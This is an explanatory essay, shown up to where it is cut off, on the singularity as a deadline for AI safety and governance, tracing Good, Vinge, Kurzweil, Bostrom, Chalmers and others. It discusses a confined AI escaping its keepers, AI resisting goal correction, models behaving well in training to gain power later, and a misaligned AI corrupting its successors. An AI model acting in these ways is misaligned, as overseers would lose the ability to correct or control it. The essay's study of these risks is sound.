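# The Singularity as a deadline for solving AI challenges: what the idea claims and why it remains contested

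## What is the singularity supposed to be?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point when machines surpass human intelligence and humans can no longer predict or control what happens next. Many people who expect it treat it as a deadline for preparing whatever safeguards, laws and treaties humans want for very capable artificial intelligence (AI). Others doubt that it will ever come, or think the change would be too gradual to call a point. Four men did most of the work of developing the idea between the 1950s and the 2000s, and each meant something slightly different by it.

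### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through a memorial article for John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who created much of game theory and did early work on the theory of computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it brought to human life. These changes seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

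This is thin evidence of what von Neumann thought, because it is a single sentence in Ulam's paraphrase and doesn't mention intelligent machines. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by shooting off to infinity. Near an *essential* singularity, the function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it doesn't settle on any of them, or even on infinity. Ulam doesn't say whether he or von Neumann had the technical sense in mind. A page later, though, he describes von Neumann's way of forecasting political events as "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it was first defined, and it breaks down at a singularity. If the two remarks are connected, von Neumann was worried that past a certain point, the earlier course of history could no longer be used to forecast what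 came next.

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, brought intelligent machines into the idea. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than any human engineer. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, which could do the same again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

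Good never used the word singularity, and most of his long paper is about how brains store and recall meaning, but he also answered two objections. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had argued on television in 1962 that a machine only as intelligent as a person wouldn't be worth building, because having children is an easier way to get a human brain. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. He gave no argument for the factor of two. That figure is important because it amounts to assuming that the human level is nothing special and that machines would pass through it quickly. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. Good answered that such a machine could gradually improve itself instead, acquiring new equipment until nobody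 would recognise it.

Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much to the world as the economist John Maynard Keynes, whom another writer had valued at 100,000 million pounds or more. He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine's value could be negative.

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer and mathematician at San Diego State University, applied von Neumann's word to Good's machines. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* includes his 2001 account of how he did so. On a panel in 1982, it occurred to him that soon after anyone built a machine equal to a human, things would become very different and in some sense unknowable, because the creative impetus would no longer come from people. He first used the phrase "technological singularity" on that panel. He then wrote a short article for the January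 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, and in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* he lists it as his first "in-print fling" at the subject.

In *Omni*, Vinge took the image of the singularity from physics. He wrote that once humans create intelligences greater than their own, history reaches a point as impossible to see into as the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. He was partly concerned with fiction, complaining that a writer who wanted to set a realistic story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible. He still explained the name the same way in a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University, saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

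The fuller case came ten years after *Omni*, in a paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four ways in which technology might produce something smarter than a human being:

- computers might "wake up" with superhuman intelligence;
- large computer networks, together with their users, might do so;
- the link between person and computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman;
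- biologists might improve the human brain.

Only one of these is AI in the ordinary sense. The rest of the argument is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a change through the survival or death of the animals that carry it. Humans can test ideas in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could do this much faster than humans would leave us about as far behind as we have left other animals, and would presumably create even smarter minds in even less time. Vinge wrote that at that point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

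For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, whereas he thought von Neumann had still been talking about normal technological progress. Without superhuman intelligence, Vinge expected a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. He also described how the singularity might fail to happen. Hardware would improve until engineers could no longer automate the design work it required, and performance would then level off. The world would have very powerful computers and a golden age, but no further progress. In 1993 he nonetheless held that if the singularity could happen, it would. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he called it "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely non-catastrophic future.

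Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, predicted the singularity by extrapolating growth curves. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that technology is an evolutionary process, which uses the products of each stage to build the next. Its speed therefore grows exponentially, meaning that it multiplies by the same factor in every period. He adds that as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more money in it, which raises the growth rate itself. In his account, each method eventually reaches its limits, as he expected the shrinking of transistors to do by 2019, and then a new method takes over and exponential growth continues.

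Kurzweil's best evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The computing speed that a fixed sum would buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He then makes a broader claim, that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every decade. On that basis, the twenty-first century would bring around 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The arithmetic is sound enough. If each decade runs at the rate it ends on, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years, and a smooth curve gives about 15,000. The premise is shakier, because anyone can look up a computer's price and speed, but there is no comparable measure of overall progress. Kurzweil's charts of the broad trend use lists of milestones from the first life to the transistor,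 and people who draw up such lists may simply remember more of the recent ones.

Four years later, Kurzweil (2005) made the word famous with *The Singularity Is Near*. He describes the singularity as a future period of technological change so fast and so deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". It includes machines that rewrite their own designs in a cycle unaided humans could not follow, and tiny robots in the capillaries of the brain, because Kurzweil expects people to merge with their technology. Vinge, by contrast, predicted in his 1993 abstract that the human era would end. Kurzweil thinks the machines would themselves be human, though not biological, and that civilisation would carry on.

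### Four claims under one name

Writers have used the word "singularity" in different senses. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler in which a character explains it as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. The character's explanation doesn't mention superhuman machines. A 2011 *New Yorker* passage in the same entry describes the singularity as the moment when AI becomes at least as strong as humankind, without referring to the speed of change.

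The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the discussion into three schools, which he named accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. The community site LessWrong matches them to Kurzweil, Vinge and Good, respectively. The sorting is useful mainly because it shows a conflict between the first two. In its strong form, the accelerating-change school holds that technology follows smooth curves and can therefore be forecast, whereas Vinge argued that nobody can forecast it past a certain point. Each school combines several beliefs, however, and weighing the evidence requires separating them into four claims.

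One claim is that machines will become smarter than humans. This claim is only about ability, and it involves two thresholds. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 was far from AGI because it could only play chess. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, which is close to what Good meant by an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge also distinguished a mind that thinks like a human but much faster, which he called weak superhumanity, from one that is better in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach a single human insight after a thousand years' worth of thinking.

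Another claim is that machines that improve themselves will far surpass humans. *Recursive self-improvement* is the use of AI to build better AI, whether humans still do most of the work or none of it. In one of the imaginary dialogues in Kurzweil's book, a character from 2004 points out that people already use machines to design machines. Charles Darwin replies that human designers still guide them, and that machines will improve themselves without this guidance only when they reach the human level. An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in AI capability that comes from AI systems designing better ones. Recursive self-improvement need not produce one, because each round might be harder than the last and yield less.

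The third claim, that the future becomes unpredictable, is about the limits of human prediction. Vinge argued that to foresee what a much smarter mind will invent, you would have to be able to invent it yourself. This seems right about details but less obviously right about outcomes. A weak chess player cannot guess a grandmaster's moves but can still predict who will win. How much the ignorance matters also depends on *alignment*, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. People who had solved alignment might not know how a superintelligence would cure a disease, but they could have good grounds to expect that it would try. If they had not solved it, they would not know what goals it would pursue or how it would pursue them.

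The last claim, that some growth curve will reach infinity at a finite date, is the closest to the mathematical origin of the word. Kurzweil illustrates it with the function 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. If x is the time left until a certain date, the curve goes to infinity at that date. Exponential growth does not do this. Something that doubles every year is very large after a century, but it is still finite in every year, and the same holds for Kurzweil's steeper curves, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

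The four men did not sign up to the same list:

| | Machines smarter than humans | Self-improving machines run far ahead | Future unpredictable | Growth reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, as Ulam reported him | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Suggested | Only the word "singularity" |
| Good | Yes | Yes | In passing | Not mentioned |
| Vinge | Yes, the essence of it | Yes | Yes | Not claimed |
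| Kurzweil | Yes | Yes | Only in part | Denied |

Kurzweil is the clearest example of someone who accepts one claim and rejects another. He was sure that machines would overtake humans and go on improving themselves. Yet he wrote that, strictly speaking, "the growth rates will still be finite", with no mathematical discontinuity. He used the phrase "rupture in the fabric of history" for how the change would look to people who had not upgraded their brains. He thought it "difficult, although not impossible" to see past the event horizon, a term for the boundary of a black hole, from behind which no light returns.

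Kurzweil agrees that nothing in nature grows to infinity, so this common objection does not count against his argument. Evidence that growth in computing power had permanently stalled, with no new method to take over, would weaken his argument badly. It would weaken Good's much less, because Good's argument requires one sufficiently clever machine and doesn't depend on any particular trend.

From here on, "the singularity" without qualification means the supposed point when machines surpass human intelligence and humans can no longer predict or control the future. "Intelligence explosion" keeps the meaning given above, and "singular growth" means a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Vinge and Kurzweil both described a loss of control. Vinge wrote of a runaway "beyond any hope of control". Kurzweil, who welcomed the prospect, expected progress to literally get out of human hands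 and called it an illusion that people could still pull the plug.

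## Why would it be a deadline, and for what?

If humans are going to lose control of events at some point, then whatever they need to get right, they need to get right before then. People who treat the singularity as a deadline usually say little more than that. Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. After the singularity, humans cannot reliably correct mistakes.
2. Some problems cause lasting harm if they are still unsolved at that point.
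3. Humans cannot safely leave those problems to the machines.
4. Solving them takes time.
5. So humans must solve them beforehand, and must start early enough to finish.

If a singularity is coming, the conclusion follows from the premises. But whether premise 1 is true depends on what kind of superintelligence people build, and premise 3 is false for many problems. Much of the disagreement about what to prepare comes from these two premises.

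### From Good's proviso to Bostrom's one chance

The argument grew out of Good's proviso that the machine be docile. According to a Gizmodo article, people who quote him often drop this condition. They also tend to drop the opening sentence of his paper: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." So Good wanted the machine built soon, and he expected it to explain how to control it. This is the risk described in premise 3, since a machine that wasn't docile could give bad instructions.

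Vinge thought Good had stopped short of the disturbing part, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He went through the ways people might keep control and rejected each one. He thought locking the machine up would fail because it would think so much faster than its captors. He compared it to a person shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that ten years for the prisoner last about five minutes for them. Within a few years, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Vinge also rejected building rules into the machine's mind, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than a machine without them, and competitors would build the one without. He thought laws against building it would only ensure that somebody else got there first.

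That left what he called initial conditions. As with an avalanche, a small push could start the Singularity, and the people who gave it would have some say in how it went, although Vinge admitted that the right push might not be clear. His thought experiment gives good reason to think that a fast, hostile mind would be hard to confine, but not that a fast mind would be hostile, because the prisoner he imagines is a human who wants to get out.

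Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, turned this into something like an engineering schedule. By "Friendly AI" he meant AI that benefits humans and does not harm them, roughly what people now call aligned AI. He described how an AI with a fixed goal could come to resist correction. If it can foresee its programmers changing that goal, it can also foresee that it would stop pursuing the current one. Judged by the current goal, that is bad, so the AI has a reason to prevent the change. Yudkowsky's remedy was to build the AI to treat its goals as uncertain guesses about what is right, and the programmers' corrections as evidence. But the programmers have to do this before the AI can resist them. His general rule was that any work on Friendliness "has to be done before the point where transhumanity is reached", meaning before AI surpasses humans.

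Nothing guarantees that the safety work will be finished by then. In Yudkowsky's account, an AI can start improving itself explosively once it has enough computing power and is good enough at rewriting its own code, and neither condition depends on progress in safety. More computing power makes AI easier to build, but it doesn't make Friendliness easier to design. He concluded that it would be best to build a Friendly AI soon after AI became feasible. He also proposed a crude safeguard, which he called a makeshift. A program that normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself a day should stop and call its programmers if it makes 50,000. This would miss a machine that made a few very large improvements, and a more mature AI might not go along with stopping unless it understood why.

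The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he compares humans facing a superintelligence to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on us than on themselves. Our one advantage is that we get to build the machine. But it looks as if "we will only get one chance", because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop us from replacing it or changing its preferences. According to an argument map of the book from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Bostrom holds that confining the machine won't be enough, and that only choosing its motives well has a chance of preventing a takeover.

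Yudkowsky had wanted to reach superintelligence quickly, but Bostrom wanted to delay it. In Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, he says that a sane and coordinated humanity would postpone superintelligence until it knew how to build it safely. Delay helps if safety research advances faster than better hardware makes it easier to build AI carelessly, and makes things worse otherwise.

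Bostrom's claim about one chance applies to *unfriendly* superintelligence, and this qualification affects premise 1. Taken strictly, premise 1 is true by definition, because loss of control is part of what "singularity" means. But whether people lose control when machines surpass them depends largely on alignment. If the machines are aligned and accept correction, people could go on fixing their mistakes, with much better help than they have now. This suggests the tidy conclusion that alignment is the only problem with a deadline and an aligned superintelligence can deal with everything else.

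### Can everything else wait?

MacAskill and Moorhouse dispute that conclusion in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in under ten years, and that the world would then have to make a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions, many of them having little to do with alignment.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for the speed-up by comparing how fast human and AI research effort can grow. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. On the trends of early 2025, the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Once AI could do a researcher's work, these trends together would let companies increase the number of AI researchers they run about 25-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate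 that making a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold, or slightly less than doubling every year, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find and researchers duplicating each other's work. Even in their conservative scenario, where AI research effort grows only fivefold a year after it matches the human total, it rises about ten million-fold in ten years.

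The obvious weakness of this argument is that research also needs laboratories, materials and time for experiments to run. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average, so fast progress in mathematics and computer science can make up for slow progress in medicine, and that abundant thinking would let people learn far more from each experiment. The point about averages supports the claim about overall progress, but it supports a deadline less well. A century of mathematics in ten years would not by itself produce a new weapon or a mine on an asteroid. Each problem arises only when its own field has advanced far enough, and some of those fields are slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse do expect robots to remove much of the physical bottleneck eventually, but that is a further prediction.

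To show what the compression would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse replay the years from 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course. The compression matters because human thinking and institutions would not speed up with the technology. If they did, Kennedy would have thought ten times faster too, and nothing would have changed. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining instead that the last century's technology came at its normal pace, but that everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

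Besides misaligned AI, their list of challenges includes new weapons, small groups seizing power, and the moral and legal status of AI systems that might be conscious. It also includes a scramble for resources in space, competition that rewards whoever is least careful, and AI that is very good at persuasion or blackmail. They count some opportunities as challenges too, because people could fail to take them. AI might be able to greatly improve public reasoning, for instance, but people might ignore it. They also expect challenges that nobody has thought of yet, just as few people in 1925 could have foreseen most of what the next century brought.

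Not all of this would do lasting harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people ended the last century richer, freer and more knowledgeable despite its many tragedies. A legislature can amend a bad law on who pays for the damage an AI agent does. Premise 2 holds only if something stops people from correcting the mistake later, usually because someone gains from it and has the power to protect it. AI could make this protection much stronger. Every regime so far has depended on supporters whose loyalty might waver, but a ruler could copy loyal software unchanged for as long as the hardware lasted.

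Some work can wait. A chemist who searches by hand for new drugs today helps patients only until AI can search much better. MacAskill and Moorhouse also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, or for technology that reshapes people's preferences, because both will probably come late. Bostrom had similarly suggested in his last chapter, as summarised by the blog Productivity Readers (2020), that people could postpone philosophical questions that a superintelligence would answer better. This seems reasonable for a question like the nature of time, but not for the question of what goals to give an AI, which its makers have to settle before they build it.

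Other work cannot wait for AI's help because the problems may come first. For example, AI that can distort public debate might well arrive before AI that is competent to govern such systems. In other cases, the chance to act disappears early. Countries are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, and these could affect how large their drone armies become. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years, so new ones could still be in force during an intelligence explosion.

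Institutions also have delays that more intelligence would not necessarily shorten. Treaties can take years to negotiate. Politicians serve terms of several years, and companies can take months or years to replace a chief executive, so the people in charge at the critical time may already hold their posts. They will also rely on what they learned beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that, when they were writing, civil servants in sensitive areas of the American and British governments could not easily use the best public AI models. If that is still true when decisions have to be made quickly, good AI advice won't help those officials much.

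All of this assumes that people manage to align superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that there is no widely accepted way to do it, and they leave the risk of AI takeover mostly to other authors. But if alignment fails, a good space treaty is worth nothing. That means multiplying the value of many of their preparations by the chance that alignment works, which hardly matters if the chance is 90% but removes most of the value if it is 10%.

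The objection weakens their case but doesn't defeat it. An engineered pandemic or a coup carried out with obedient AI could happen before anyone builds a superintelligence. Preparing for these is worthwhile whatever happens afterwards. It may also make alignment more likely to succeed, because the people in power when superintelligence arrives will influence how carefully companies build it.

### What kind of deadline each problem has

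| Problem | When the chance to act runs out | How much later AI could help |
|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment | Before an AI can resist or evade correction | Only as far as people can trust the AI that helps |
| Concentration of power | When a group can seize power with AI short of superintelligence | Little, because the group would control it |
| Weapons | When each weapon becomes easy to build | A great deal with defences, if they are ready in time |
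| International agreements | While nobody yet knows who will come out ahead | Some, with bargaining and checking compliance |
| Legal status of digital minds | No single date, but early laws and habits may stick | More with the philosophy than with the politics |

Technical alignment has the strictest deadline. At present, people can notice when a model misbehaves and train it to stop, and a company can withdraw a bad model. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how these safeguards could fail with a smarter system. It might behave well during training because it expects to gain power later, and it could have made many copies of itself by the time anyone found out. AI could help with alignment research, but people would need some reason to trust it, which is itself an alignment problem. That problem may be easier, since people can still check much of the work of a system that is no smarter than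 they are.

Humans could seize power with AI's help even earlier. A dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to shoot protesters or change sides. An automated army removes that check. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such a takeover should be easier than one by AI alone, because the AI would have willing human helpers who start with money, official positions or troops. This seems right, but it also requires the AI to obey the plotters, so partial success at alignment makes this danger worse.

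The deadline for defending against each weapon is when that weapon is ready, not the singularity. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about engineered pathogens that spread easily and kill nearly everyone they infect, and about insect-sized drones, one for every person on Earth, that would fit in a single large aircraft hangar. Governments could stockpile protective equipment and install germ-killing ultraviolet lights years before anyone makes such a pathogen, and the case for doing so doesn't depend on a theory of superintelligence.

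International agreements are unusual because they are easier to reach while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. Suppose a country thinks it has a one in five chance of winning and controlling everything afterwards. It should prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's power and resources, as long as the first fifth is worth more to it than each later one. Once a winner is clear, the winner no longer has this reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the period before then the "veil of ignorance", a phrase borrowed from philosophy. The reasoning fails for leaders who feel sure of winning, or who want domination for its own sake. The countries would also have to believe each other's promises, which MacAskill and Moorhouse admit is very hard to arrange.

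The deadline for settling the legal status of digital minds, meaning AI systems that might be conscious or deserve moral concern, is the hardest to estimate. There are no agreed criteria for consciousness in machines. Companies have commercial reasons both to make AI companions that act as if they had feelings and to train AI systems to deny having any, so a system's behavior will be poor evidence of whether it is conscious. The legal questions are also hard. If each copy of an AI had a vote, whichever system copied itself fastest would win elections. Rights to own property or refuse work might give AI systems less reason to deceive people, but might also make it easier for them to take over. A superintelligence might settle the philosophical questions, but by then owners could depend on vast numbers of unprotected digital workers and would resist any change. The deadline therefore depends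 on how quickly such habits form, and there is little evidence on that.

### Why speed leaves less time

Premise 4, that solving these problems takes time, has held up best. In 2001 Yudkowsky predicted that Friendliness would take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of an AI. Twenty-four years later, MacAskill and Moorhouse still found no agreed solution. People also may not use all the time they have before the singularity. According to one argument in the Karlsruhe map of Bostrom's book, society will start to prepare seriously only once work on superintelligence is under way. If so, the worst combination is a late start followed by fast progress.

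The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) begins *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper mainly about the mathematics of growth, by explaining why the speed itself is dangerous. He thinks recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it. AI capabilities would advance faster relative to safety research, to deliberation inside the company building the AI, and to society's ability to understand and respond. AI could do safety research too, but boards, courts and parliaments would still have to meet, read and argue, and faster machines would not speed that up very much.

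His next reason is that when each new model is a small step up from the last, people find out what goes wrong with a moderately powerful system before anyone builds a very powerful one. Recursive self-improvement could make the steps so large that the moderately powerful systems never appear. A company could keep the steps small by releasing models more often, but people would then have less time to study each one. Bostrom's claim that humans get one chance is much closer to the truth if weaker systems exist for only a few weeks than if they first fail in visible and survivable ways that give people some practice.

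Ord also expects a wider gap between the leader and its rivals. If capability by some measure doubles every year, a six-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of about 1.4, but if it doubles every month, the same lead is a factor of 64. A lead that would once have meant better products could then be enough to dominate everyone else, so faster progress also brings forward the deadline for preventing a concentration of power.

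Finally, one misaligned AI might deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it, because it would be helping to build them. Ord gives these reasons in a single paragraph, as likely effects rather than established results. The last reason assumes an AI that has its own goals and can hide them from the people checking its work, while the point about learning assumes only that large steps replace small ones.

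### The point of no return

The point of no return is the moment after which humans can no longer change the outcome. It cannot come later than the singularity, which by definition includes humans losing control, but it can easily come earlier. If a singularity is ten years away and a treaty takes six years to negotiate and put into force, governments that have not begun within four years will be too late, even though nothing dramatic has happened and AI may still be worse than humans at many things.

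Similarly, if a small group uses AI of middling ability to take over a country, the superintelligence that arrives later will belong to that group, and the coup will have been the point of no return for everyone else. If a misaligned AI corrupts its successors, as Ord fears, the last chance to prevent this is while people are still training and checking the first AI.

People can also lose their leverage long before they lose control. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI researchers could form a union of concerned computer scientists and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. This could work only while the companies need them, because once AI does the research, a strike by human researchers would not stop it. People across a whole society may lose leverage more slowly, as they hand over work and decisions to more competent machines. Each step could be voluntary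 and even sensible, but together they could leave humans with very little influence.

It might be hard to tell when the point had passed. Vinge expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers responsible, who would say they had only been tweaking some parameters. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry more about a run of modest advances, none of which seems to need a response. They suggest agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as AI automating half the work of machine learning researchers. By then, though, the researchers' union would already have lost much of its power, and it might be too late for a treaty that takes six years.

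## Is there a sound argument that machines will far outpace us?

The strictest of these deadlines exist only if machines far outpace people. Good had argued in a few sentences that they would, because each machine could design a better one. David Chalmers, a philosopher who works mainly on consciousness, thought academics had neglected this reasoning. He restated it with numbered premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. His version is valid, meaning the conclusion follows from the premises, but it is sound only if the premises are also true. That depends largely on one assumption, for which he gave very little evidence.

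### Chalmers's three steps

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" in his usage is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
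3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he allows far more time than Vinge or Kurzweil. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over a half.

Every line also carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, including people, from using their ability to build other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a legal ban, or a machine's decision that having a successor was against its interests. Chalmers does not count everything that prevents a singularity as a defeater, because the argument would then amount to the claim that there will be a singularity unless something prevents it. He thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, with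 people or machines choosing not to continue. When he raised this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI, because doing so would probably let a foreign power build it first.

Chalmers supports the first step in two ways. The brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. The argument from evolution is the weaker of the two. Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that even if intelligence evolved on very few planets, we would still find ourselves on one of them, so its appearance here is poor evidence that it is easy to produce. Chalmers accepted in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that such doubts left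 evolution with only a secondary role. Some philosophers hold that a simulated brain might understand nothing, but Chalmers replies that he is judging intelligence purely by what a system does. A machine that acted like a superintelligence would transform the world whether or not it had a mind.

The second step requires the method that produces human-level AI to be "extendible", or easy to improve. Biological reproduction makes human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at reproducing doesn't make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain more and more exactly isn't extendible either, because it only gives you the same brain. But engineers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, and whatever got them to the human level should take them a little further. To reject this step, you would have to think either that human intelligence is at or near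 a ceiling or that our ability to build minds stops at exactly our own level, and neither seems likely.

That leaves the third step, a stricter form of Good's argument. Chalmers calls the first AI+ AI₁ and its maker AI₀. AI₁ is more intelligent than its maker by some amount, δ (delta). It can therefore build a machine its maker couldn't, AI₂, which Chalmers assumes will be at least δ more intelligent than AI₁. AI₂ can then build AI₃, and so on. The process doesn't have to continue forever. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, and we count a hundred times the human level as AI++, 49 generations are enough.

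The argument depends on the assumption that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. His evidence is that small differences in design ability seem to make a large difference to what people design. For example, Alan Turing helped create the computer, while an average person would have created nothing important.

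A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley showed how much depends on this thesis with a parody of Good's argument. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to be better at teaching than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, leading to a teaching explosion that nobody actually expects. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the pupils' brains eventually limit how much they can improve. As Chalmers notes, designing AI may differ from teaching in these respects. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't make Good's argument convincing.

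### When endless improvement adds up to very little

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that machines could keep improving forever and still approach a limit. Suppose the cleverest people score 100 on some scale of intelligence, and the first machine to beat them scores 101. It builds a machine that is half a point better, which builds one a quarter of a point better, and so on. Every machine builds a better one, as Good supposed, but after ten generations the total gain over people is only 1.998 points, and no machine will ever score 102. Chalmers had considered a similar case in percentages, where a 10% gain leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded, those gains level off about 21% above the starting point.

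To rule this out, Chalmers needs a minimum size for the gains. He replied to McDermott that the argument already has one, because each machine in the series is by definition at least δ better than its maker. This answers the logical objection, but a definition can't guarantee that such machines will exist. Someone still has to establish the proportionality thesis, which says that a machine δ better than its maker can build another that is δ better again. Chalmers agreed that this was the key issue and admitted he had no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper concentrated on this issue.

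The argument doesn't need a fixed minimum gain. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards nothing, but their total eventually passes any number, although it takes 12,367 generations to gain ten points. The conclusion therefore depends on how quickly the gains shrink, which no one can work out just by thinking harder about Good's argument.

A minimum gain per generation also doesn't determine how long the process takes. At a month per generation, 49 generations take about four years. But if the first takes a month and each later one takes 10% longer than the one before, they take 88 years. Chalmers gets his "soon after" from a separate assumption, that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than ours. In the extreme case, which Yudkowsky described in 1996, the machines' speed doubles after two years, then after one year, then after six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into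 four years. This is the same halving series, but it has the opposite result because the waiting times shrink instead of the gains. In practice the waiting times can't shrink forever, which is one reason Ord thinks growth to infinity is less likely than many models suggest.

### Bostrom's fraction

Bostrom's version in *Superintelligence* replaces the chain of machines with a fraction:

*speed of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

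Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to add one more unit of intelligence. An intelligence explosion happens if optimisation power is high while recalcitrance stays low for long enough.

At first, all the effort comes from people. Once the system can help, its contribution grows with its intelligence, and Bostrom supposes that a system twice as intelligent supplies twice the effort. The rate of progress then depends on recalcitrance, the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the two changes cancel out and progress is steady. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, though perhaps at a modest rate. Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls, so that a system twice as intelligent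 needs only half as much effort for the next unit and improves four times as fast. In his worked example, intelligence has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and would be infinite at 18.

It is odd to assume that improvement gets easier as you do more of it. Bostrom's evidence for this is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Adding in progress in software, he supposes that the capacity of AI systems doubles every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Each unit of improvement would then take less effort as capacity rises.

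### Thorstad's five doubts

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks neither argument comes close to supporting its conclusion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes only the claims about growth. The hypothesis he rejects is that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, and that this growth will continue until there is a radical break in human history, with our fate in the hands of machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than we are.

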